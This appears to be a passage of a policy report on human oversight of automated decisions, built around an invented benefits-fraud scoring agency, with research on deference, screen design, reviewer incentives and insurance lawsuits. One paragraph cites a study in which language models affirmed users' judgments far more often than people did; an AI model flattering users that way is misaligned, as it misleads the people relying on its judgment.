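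Layers of oversight can also lead each overseer to leave a problem to another. The seminar group found this risk between two designated overseers when it documented the hiring example in detail. The example also leaves intervention to the overseers' discretion and sets no level of disparity at which the technician must stop the scoring. An agency could copy this arrangement just by naming three people on a form, so a regulator should ask which findings require each person to act.

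### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. Oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more accountable.

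The two definitions overlap heavily, although they seem to separate ability from results. The first does require the person to be in a position to monitor the system properly, but it also requires better decisions, which are a result. The EDPS's definition of "meaningful" is also stricter than the legal test of meaningful involvement. A caseworker who reads every file, hears from every claimant and still makes the decisions worse would probably pass the legal test, but would not provide meaningful oversight in the EDPS's sense.

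The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so there is no formal conflict, but anyone who uses the word "meaningful" in a statute should say which sense they intend. The EDPS also concentrates on real-time oversight, in which a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. This focus suits wrongful suspensions but would not cover the agency's analyst, who looks at a year's claims together.

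### Should the caseworker just follow the software?

All these definitions assume that human oversight is worth having, but Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk given in February, that in some situations it isn't. According to Himmelreich, people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they trust their own judgment and ignore the AI when its advice would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who know their own limits should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens. If they don't, third parties may make the commitment for them. By this reasoning, the agency's director could presumably order caseworkers to confirm every flag.

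The abstract of the talk does not give the evidence for the claim about difficult cases. Suppose the claim is true of our caseworker, who cannot tell the easy flags from the hard ones. In this invented example, the software is correct on 80% of each kind, while the caseworker is correct on 95% of the easy flags and 55% of the hard ones.

| Policy | Right decisions on 4,000 easy flags | Right decisions on 1,000 hard flags | Total |
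|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Caseworker decides every case | 3,800 | 550 | 4,350 |
| Follow the software on hard flags only | 3,800 | 800 | 4,600 |

The caseworker misjudges the hard cases, as Himmelreich says, but following the software every time would still add 350 mistakes. If the caseworker were right about only 85% of the easy flags, following the software would be slightly better, with 4,000 correct decisions against 3,950. So the argument for complete deference depends on who is more accurate overall, and showing that caseworkers misjudge difficulty is not enough to establish that. Their misjudgment does support the policy in the last row, provided that someone else identifies the hard cases, perhaps by finding from past investigations that caseworkers do badly with self-employed claimants.

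Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects a more general argument for deference. The argument is that if a source reliably outperforms you, you should let its verdict replace your own reasons, because mixing the two can only lower your accuracy. Lange objects that even a superior source may not have considered everything you know. Such gaps are harder to notice with an AI, because it often gives no reasons and its good record makes people assume that it has considered everything.

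Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI that has been shown to be reliable, except in four situations: the question is outside the area where the AI has been validated, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. In our agency, a payslip that the software never processed would be evidence that the AI did not consider, and the points for birth abroad would be systematic bias.

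Himmelreich could answer that the caseworker must still notice when an exception applies, and that people are bad at this kind of judgment. This is a reasonable objection, but the agency can turn some exceptions into simple checks, such as whether the claimant has sent a document since the software last ran. Lange also hopes that looking for exceptions will maintain people's skills. That seems optimistic if exceptions are rare, since a caseworker who confirms 49 flags out of 50 gets little practice at anything else.

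Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. Lange mentions accountability, responsibility and autonomy, and a claimant may want a hearing from someone they can persuade. If a caseworker must follow the software, nothing the claimant says will change the decision. Deference does not remove all accountability, because the director could still answer for the policy as a whole. But it does make the decision automated in practice, and an agency that ordered its caseworkers to confirm every flag would have a hard time arguing that Article 22 did not apply.

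Deference cannot correct a wrongful rule either. A caseworker who always follows the software will carry out the discrimination against claimants born abroad, and checking each flag will not stop it. Himmelreich's argument is strongest against case-by-case review, and someone could accept all of it and still want an analyst with the power to halt the system. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, calls oversight a necessary safeguard that may prove to be an illusion of control. It similarly proposes building oversight into an organisation's structure instead of relying on people to approve outputs.

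### Writing a definition into law

| Definition in the statute | What it would cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Suspensions that no person approved | Approvals without reading; claims that the software never flags |
| Ability, using the four conditions | Reviewers who lack authority, information, attention or proper motives | Able reviewers who still make decisions worse; rules that no overseer has power to change |
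| Results, using *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Wrong flags confirmed and right flags overturned; patterns that only the systemic layer can see | What happened in one claimant's case; harms that nobody measures |
| The EDPS's "meaningful" and "effective" together | Formal review that improves nothing; unfair or unaccountable outcomes | Monitoring after decisions take effect, if the law keeps the real-time focus; how to choose when fairness and accuracy conflict |

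A regulator can use more than one definition. A benefits statute could bar an agency from stopping a payment until an official who is free to refuse has examined the evidence and decided to stop it. A claimant could enforce that rule in a single case. The statute could also require the agency to show every year that its review prevents more harm than it causes, weighing wrongful suspensions against overpayments at a ratio set by the legislature. The inspector would then need both the case files and the yearly figures. Checking these costs more than checking a log, but it makes it hard for an agency to comply by having officials simply sign off on decisions.

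Even with this wording, the agency would miss the points for birth abroad if it counted only wrong decisions. The statute would have to treat selecting people for investigation because of their birthplace as a harm in itself, and require somebody to compare the people the software flags with those it doesn't.

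## Designing the screen and the steps of review

A law can require an official to examine the evidence before stopping a payment. But what the official notices depends partly on what the screen shows first, what it leaves out, and how much work it takes to disagree with the system.

### One claim on two screens

Suppose our agency's software flags a cleaner who declared wages of €900 for March. Because of a fault, the system counted those wages twice and recorded €1,800.

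On a poorly designed screen, the caseworker first sees a red "87 out of 100" and the words "Suspend payment". The payslips are in another program. One click confirms the suspension and brings up the next claim, but to disagree, the caseworker has to fill in a form that takes ten minutes and goes to the manager. A diligent caseworker could still find the mistake, but nothing on the screen points to it.

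On a better screen, the caseworker first sees the declared income, the employer's records and the payslips, without a score. They record whether the documents show undeclared income: yes, no or can't tell. After they answer, the screen explains that the claim was flagged because recorded wages exceed declared wages by €900, and it links to the two payroll entries. The entries have the same date and reference number, so the caseworker rejects the flag. Confirming and rejecting a flag each require one line of explanation. If the caseworker answers "can't tell", the claim goes to a named senior colleague, and the cleaner's payments continue in the meantime.

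*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the main American food-benefit programme. It proposes flags of this kind, which show the specific discrepancy and the information needed to check it. It assumes five minutes per flag, which would be about 417 hours a year in our agency. But no caseworker took part in the simulation, and the evidence for the individual design choices is uneven.

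### Judging the claim before seeing the score

Researchers call a step that makes people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial with 199 people, in which three such steps reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. The steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

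A larger trial tested the order of the steps directly (Yan, 2026, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

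When the recommendation was misleading, the group that judged first got 53.5% of the answers right, compared with 37.3% for the other group. It copied the whole recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the recommendation was right, the group that judged first scored 65.2% and the other group 66.2%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out that judging first modestly reduces accuracy when the recommendation is right.

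*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found no overall gain from delaying advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict immediately or could ask for it, which they did in 26.5% of trials. In another, 86 people decided alone and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, barely above the AI's own 92.5% and not significantly better than when they saw every verdict from the start.

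These results may conflict less than they seem to. The face-matching AI was wrong in only 7.5% of trials. If only 7.5% of the recommendations to Yan's trainees had been misleading, and their accuracy on each kind of item had stayed the same, the advantage of judging first would have shrunk from almost 8 percentage points to 0.3. At our agency's error rate of one flag in five, the advantage would be about 2.4 points. The gain is small, but it would come entirely from cases in which the software had wrongly flagged someone.

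Showing the AI's verdict only when the person disagrees with it hides errors that both make. When the face-matching AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake on their own about 26% of the time, so they saw no warning.

Judging first does not stop the AI's advice from influencing people either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants who had already made their own estimates moved them about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. People may also resist such steps. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often disliked the most effective ones, calling them frustrating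 or cumbersome. A frustrated caseworker may click "yes" just to get to the score.

Our agency's caseworkers see only flagged claims, so they know before opening a file that the software flagged it. To hide this, the agency would have to mix unflagged claims into the queue. Adding one for every four flagged claims would mean 1,250 extra reviews a year, or about 104 hours at five minutes each. Caseworkers would also see a few of the 95,000 claims that nobody currently reviews.

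### Showing how sure the system is

Confidence scores are meant to help reviewers judge when to be careful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface features and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Asking people about their own confidence made little difference.

But people respond to a confidence score even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the displayed certainty was high and 47% when it was low, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

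Even an informative confidence score may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people were more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study it covers, hedged wording reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

The way a system displays uncertainty also affects how people review its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led them to open fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer care, low displayed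 confidence reduced agreement with the AI and made diagnosis take longer. The extra time is useful only if the system really is less reliable when it displays low confidence.

An agency may also use a system's confidence scores to decide which outputs a person reviews. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, illustrates this with an experiment in routing a language model's outputs, but cautions that the scores were not validated measures of confidence in the final answer. If our agency sent caseworkers only the flags with confidence below 90%, nobody would review a mistaken flag scored at 90% or above.

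The supplier should therefore have to show that its scores track accuracy before displaying them. Even then, a plain warning that the software often miscounts irregular wages would probably be more useful to a caseworker, who would then know which document to open.

### When explanations increase reliance

Written explanations, a popular remedy for blind trust, have been disappointing. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added AI-written analysis to predictions of income and reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their reliance on the predictions, whether they saw it all at once or in sequence.

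*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that adding written reasoning to the AI's label increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%.

More detail can also make a system look better than it is for the people it affects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest. They overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the plainest display and only 35.4% with the richest. The richer display made people agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. At those rates, our agency's figures would look like this:

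| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags confirmed | 562 | 646 |
| Right flags overturned | 1,288 | 904 |
| All mistakes | 1,850 | 1,550 |

The agency could truthfully report 300 fewer mistakes a year, although 84 more people would wrongly lose their benefits.

A message's wording can matter more than its length. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased system recommended an action, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system gave only a descriptive flag. By the same logic, "recorded wages exceed declared wages" is a better message for our caseworker than "suspend payment".

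### Which documents the reviewer can see

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations had this effect only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help.

The easiest way to reduce that effort is to put the documents on the same screen. Warren and colleagues did this, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Written explanations replaced some of this reading. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and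 no backlog, so a busy office might see a larger effect.

The court assistant that Worledge and colleagues built finds passages that bear on a legal requirement and checks that they appear in the case file before it writes a recommendation. A reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. When judging whether the creditor had properly documented the debtor's address, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the assistant alone 89%, and students with the assistant 92%. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided without it.

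A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. In the cleaner's case, for example, both payroll entries exist and the software could cite them accurately, but the payslip, which shows one month's wages, clears the cleaner. A good screen must therefore include documents that the software did not cite, especially anything the claimant has sent.

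### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

On the weak screen, a caseworker who rejected all 1,000 wrong flags would spend about 167 hours a year filling in forms. Confirming them at five seconds each would take less than an hour and a half. This gives caseworkers an obvious incentive to confirm wrong flags, but there seems to be no controlled study that varies only this difference in effort, so the size of its effect in practice is unknown.

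Written reasons do have a legitimate purpose. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests that if warnings to take more care over uncertain predictions led to biased overrides, an organisation might have to require documented reasons for overriding. This is a fair concern, given how the bankers' preferences influenced their choice of borrowers, but a caseworker can also confirm a flag out of prejudice. Giving a reason for every decision, at 30 seconds each, would take about 42 hours a year, a quarter of the time the one-sided forms would take, and would record why caseworkers agreed as well as why they disagreed. To discourage them from pasting in the same sentence each time, the screen could require them to select the document that settled the question.

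Defaults can also favour one answer. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, students had ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which helped the creditor. The equivalent in our agency would be to stop somebody's payment because the caseworker ran out of time.

### Passing on a claim that nobody can decide

The file does not always settle a claim, and reviewers with AI advice may be reluctant to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. People gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident about them. Rewarding accuracy helped somewhat, but people with AI advice still said "I don't know" much less often than people without it.

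Answering questions in an experiment is different from sending a claim to a colleague, and a tired caseworker might be glad to pass on the work. Still, an agency should not rely on a "can't tell" button alone. It could also escalate claims automatically when a payslip is missing, or when the caseworker's first judgment contradicts the score. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes escalation in terms of triggers, named parties and response times. The agency might, for example, send a claim with a missing payslip to a named senior caseworker, who has five working days to obtain it. The payment must continue during those days so that escalation does not amount to suspending it.

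The review process should also include a step for reporting rejected flags. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers report their actions to the other layers of oversight. If the caseworker's note about the duplicate wages reaches a technician, the agency can look for other claimants affected by the same fault.

### What overseers asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to oversee an AI's grades for student answers and then draw the interface they would have liked. They ran four workshops, each with three psychologists or computer scientists who had graded exams before. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee the grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

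The tutors wanted to know what their job was, where the AI was strong or weak, and whether their work made a difference to students. They also wanted contact with other people. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, which could make a full day of this work more bearable. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on, for example, extreme scores or students who had narrowly failed.

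Two groups of graders left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task, because they felt that separate buttons drew them back into grading. This design would be wrong for our agency. The graders were supervising a system that awarded marks by itself, whereas our caseworker has to decide each claim. Nobody tested whether the prototypes help people catch errors, and the confidence scores that three of the groups requested have had mixed results in experiments.

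### A failure between the supplier and the agency

The supplier builds the screen, but the agency decides when caseworkers open a claim and what they must do next. The law gives both little detail. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI Act requires information about a system's accuracy and limitations but does not specify how detailed it must be.

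Suppose the supplier adds a line to the screen that reads "No conflicting documents". It tests the screen on complete files, where the line is always accurate. The agency tells caseworkers to decide each flag within 24 hours, although its post room takes three days to scan letters. The cleaner sends in the payslip promptly, but the caseworker opens the claim before anyone has scanned it. The screen shows "No conflicting documents" because the file contains no documents, and the caseworker takes this as a sign that the cleaner has no answer to the flag.

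The supplier does not know about the post room, and the agency does not know that the screen shows the same message for an empty folder as for a full one. Each could inspect its own part and find nothing wrong. They would discover the problem only by testing the screen together, on real claims and at the agency's normal pace. To fix it, the supplier changes the message to "No documents received", and the agency starts counting the 24 hours once the post has been scanned or the claimant's deadline has passed.

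### One claim at a time

Even the stronger screen would not reveal the extra points for birth abroad, because a caseworker who judges every claim correctly on its documents still sees only one claim at a time.

Some workshop participants wanted to see statistics on all the grades, such as the distribution of points, alongside the individual answers. A similar chart of our agency's 5,000 flags would show how many concern people born abroad, but it would leave out the claimants the software never flagged.

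## Giving reviewers authority, time and protection

The cleaner's payslip is no help to a caseworker who has no time to open it, or whose manager punishes staff for rejecting flags. Better interface design cannot fix either problem, because the agency sets the workload and decides what happens to staff who disagree with the software.

### 9.6 minutes a claim

Suppose our agency budgets 800 staff hours a year to review its 5,000 flags, with four caseworkers each spending about four hours a week on them alongside their other work. Each flag then gets an average of 9.6 minutes, or about 8.2 if training and meetings take up 15% of the hours.

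How the agency divides review time among the flags matters more than the average. If 4,500 of the flags are simple and take six minutes each, they use 450 hours. That leaves 350 hours for the other 500, or 42 minutes each, which is long enough to phone the claimant and an employer. A target of ten minutes per claim would undermine this approach, because caseworkers would miss it by spending 42 minutes on a hard file and could meet it by confirming the flag without reading the file.

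People who never review a claim can also change the reviewers' workload. If the director lowers the threshold so that the software flags 8,000 claims, and the budget stays the same, reviewers have six minutes for each one. The agency's written oversight procedure would stay the same, so an inspector who read it would not see the change.

### Targets, fear and missing expertise

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and often sent a debt notice where the two differed. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without a proper review. The EDPS thinks staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice. If so, more training would have achieved little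 while those targets remained.

The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres where clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100 discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The clerks still had the legal authority to change profiles, but they could not freely use it. A job description would not show this, so an inspector should ask to see recent overrides and find out what happened to the people who made them.

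Reviewers may also lack expertise. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the score. Someone who doesn't know what a score measures can hardly explain why it is wrong in a particular case.

A caseworker who notices that the fraud score adds points for being born abroad may have no channel for reporting the rule. They could tell their manager, but the manager may have bought the software or may not know who can change it.

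### What the insurance lawsuits have established so far

Several American lawsuits accuse health insurers of using doctors as a formality. As of the latest filings, from September 2026, no court has ruled on whether they did.

The case against Cigna concerns software called PxDx, which compares a patient's procedure with the diagnosis. The plaintiffs' statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) alleges that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, puts the alleged speed at about one claim a second in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). At that speed, one caseworker could confirm all 5,000 of our agency's flags in 83 minutes.

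Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of the suit proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, mentions a trial date of 30 November 2027 and a parallel case in Connecticut.

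The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people. A tool called nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care. Accounts of the case often include a 90% "error rate". Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can infer little from these about the other 99,800 denials, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

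The allegation more relevant to oversight is that staff risked discipline if they missed a target for keeping patients' stays close to the tool's forecast. Potter, relying on reporting by the news site STAT, describes internal documents that set the 2023 target at within 1% of the forecast. For a forecast of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If they applied it to an average, staff could offset a long stay with a short one, but would still have had a reason to doubt their own decisions to depart from the forecast.

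UnitedHealth rejects the central accusation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that qualified physicians decide what care is medically necessary. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denies nearly all the allegations. Humana, another insurer facing a suit over nH Predict, gives a similar reply in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025).

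The remaining claims in the UnitedHealth case are mainly about contracts. The insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The magistrate judge cited a Senate staff report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong.

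The same order requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend what care to cover, along with its AI Review Board's documents on the tool. A regulator could usefully ask any organisation for the same records, because they show what happens to staff who disagree with the tool. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September it asked both sides to propose extensions, so that date may have changed.

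### When it pays to stop reading

Reviewers may stop reading files even without an explicit target. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who earns a reward γ for a correct decision, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ when they work out the answer themselves. P_H is the reviewer's chance of being right if they do the work, and P_AI is the system's chance. A self-interested reviewer accepts the system's answer whenever

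P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The reviewer may therefore defer to a system that is less accurate than they are, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. For example, a caseworker might be right 90% of the time after reading a file, while the software is right 80% of the time. If a correct decision earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and the effort of reading counts as a loss of 0.3 points, the caseworker accepts any system that is right at least 75% of the time, so they confirm every flag without reading the file. Increasing the penalty to three points raises that threshold to 82.5%, which makes reading worthwhile.

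This suggests that an agency could fix inattention with harsher penalties, but the model assumes that the agency punishes every mistake. Real agencies notice some mistakes more often than others. An auditor can find the overpayment that follows a wrong override, while the agency may learn of a wrongful suspension only if the claimant appeals. The last row of the table therefore assumes that the agency discovers every wrong override but only one wrongful suspension in ten.

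| Penalty | Average points per flag for confirming unread | Average points per flag for reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for every mistake | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 points for every mistake | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 points for every mistake the agency discovers | 0.74 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the caseworker would do better to confirm everything even if reading the file took no effort. Raising the penalty further would only make confirming more attractive. Many caseworkers care about claimants and would read the file anyway, but an agency shouldn't rely on them to act against their own interests every day. It should look equally hard for both kinds of mistake before punishing either.

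*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for deciding independently, but the agency would have trouble telling a caseworker who had read the file from one who had left it open for five minutes. Caught errors are easier to verify, but paying for each one becomes expensive as the software improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that, under some payment schemes, the cost of sustaining people's effort can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate. If one flag in five is wrong, a €10 bonus is worth an average of €2 per file to a caseworker who catches every error. If one in 100 is wrong, the bonus would have to be €200 to give the same incentive.

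Penalties could instead fall on the company that sells the oversight. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider that promises to pay its client if the human backup fails. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the provider must promise twice the loss for the client to break even on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that large unless they recognise a legitimate interest in keeping the human backup, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so. The model covers contracts between businesses and does not predict how a penalty would affect the overseer. Bauer also assumes that only such a pledge can prove that the backup works, but a client could test the reviewers directly. The provider would pay the client, so the money might not reach the claimant.

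### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, and that federal investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case is instructive partly because she was at fault, since it is easy to stop looking for other causes once the nearest person is found to have made a real mistake.

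In *Don't blame me*, an experiment on responsibility, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee ten simulated drone delivery flights, each of which ran into trouble. Participants had seven seconds to choose among six actions. For some participants, an AI greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. People with only one action left made the best decisions, but felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. People with two actions left felt about as responsible as people with all six.

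Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can safely remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the last flight, just before participants rated their responsibility, every action led to a crash. Participants with two or more options apparently felt responsible even though no option could have saved the drone. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of having control. If an agency gave its caseworkers a second button that changed nothing, they might blame themselves for the result.

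The experiment measured how people felt about a pretend drone, and its findings may not apply to an office where someone could lose their job. They are still a reason for investigators to be cautious when an overseer accepts the blame. After a wrongful suspension, the agency should find out how long the caseworker had to review the case, which documents were on the screen and what happened to colleagues who had rejected flags. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for root causes before blaming the operator.

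### What the remedies cost

Protecting reviewers who override the system is the cheapest remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm a reviewer's career. Our agency could forbid managers to use override counts in appraisals or to discipline anyone for an honest decision that turns out wrong. The AI Act offers less protection. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a flag does not count as reporting a breach. The leaked draft included protection for overseers, but lawmakers did not keep it.

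The other remedies take staff time. The table adds that time to the 800 hours, assuming that the first caseworker proposes 4,000 suspensions a year and that a second review takes as long as the first.

| Remedy | Extra hours a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for honest overrides | Almost none | Harder to discipline a caseworker who overrides out of prejudice |
| Staffing for an average of 15 minutes per flag | 450 | Managers may turn the average into a limit |
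| Second reviewer for every proposed suspension | 640 | Adds little if both reviewers trust the score |
| Second reviewer for one proposed suspension in ten | 64 | Leaves 3,600 suspensions with one reviewer |
| Replacing one of the four caseworkers each year, with 40 hours of training | 40 | Loses experience |
| One-hour case meeting every fortnight | 104 | Can spread a shared prejudice |

Staffing should rise with the number of flags. If each review takes 15 minutes, lowering the threshold to flag 3,000 more claims would require another 750 hours, which the director would have to find before making the change.

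A second reviewer is more useful when the two reviewers work independently. If each misses 40% of the 1,000 wrong flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 160. If the same misleading score causes both to err, both could miss nearly 400. The EDPS distinguishes checking in sequence, where the second person sees the first person's decision, from checking in parallel, where neither sees the other's. Parallel review is better at preventing the first decision from influencing the second, but the agency would also have to hide the score.

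Johann Laux's proposal, which the EDPS summarises, assumes that overseers may be wrong, biased or self-interested. Laux calls for "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust by preparing for their own failure. In our agency, the director would have to justify using the fraud score in a detailed report. The people who audit the caseworkers would have a narrow mandate, and their terms would be limited to keep them from growing too close to the agency. More than one person would take part in oversight. Claimants could go to court, and the agency would publish how its reviewers performed in tests and whether they relied on AI themselves.

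This distrust conflicts with the protection reviewers need, because a caseworker who knows that someone will check their overrides may stop making them. The agency can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of confirmations and overrides together. It should also treat an honest mistake as a reason to look at the process, and reserve discipline for prejudice or neglect. Some caseworkers will still feel watched, but without any checks, nobody would notice if a caseworker overturned wrong flags mainly for claimants born in the country.

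Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. Professionals develop expertise through dealings with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, Banks argues, so the quality of oversight depends on those relationships too. A confident AI answer may discourage someone from asking a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

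That study has little bearing on fraud scores, which don't involve flattery. The broader argument is still useful for an agency, because a caseworker who sees one odd payroll entry may think nothing of it until three colleagues mention the same thing. The fortnightly meeting lets them compare cases, and if a technician attends, they can trace the entries to the software. The meeting could also be the missing route for reporting a faulty rule, as long as somebody outside the caseworkers' line of management must answer each report in writing by a fixed date.

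### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 already regulates several of these conditions. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. It applies to automated systems that take or support decisions about workers, whether or not the systems use AI.

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. A caseworker with equivalent protection would no longer have to argue that the word "support" in the AI Act includes protection from retaliation.

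A platform must also evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect the people who work for it. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. This gives the evaluators a way to challenge a rule.

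The directive does not say how many staff are enough, so a platform can defend almost any number until a court or regulator disagrees. Two years is also a long time between evaluations, since our agency would produce 2,000 wrong flags in that period. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but Uber's dispute with its drivers in Amsterdam showed how hard it is to establish what that human did. Article 11 helps somewhat, because workers can request a review of such a decision and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

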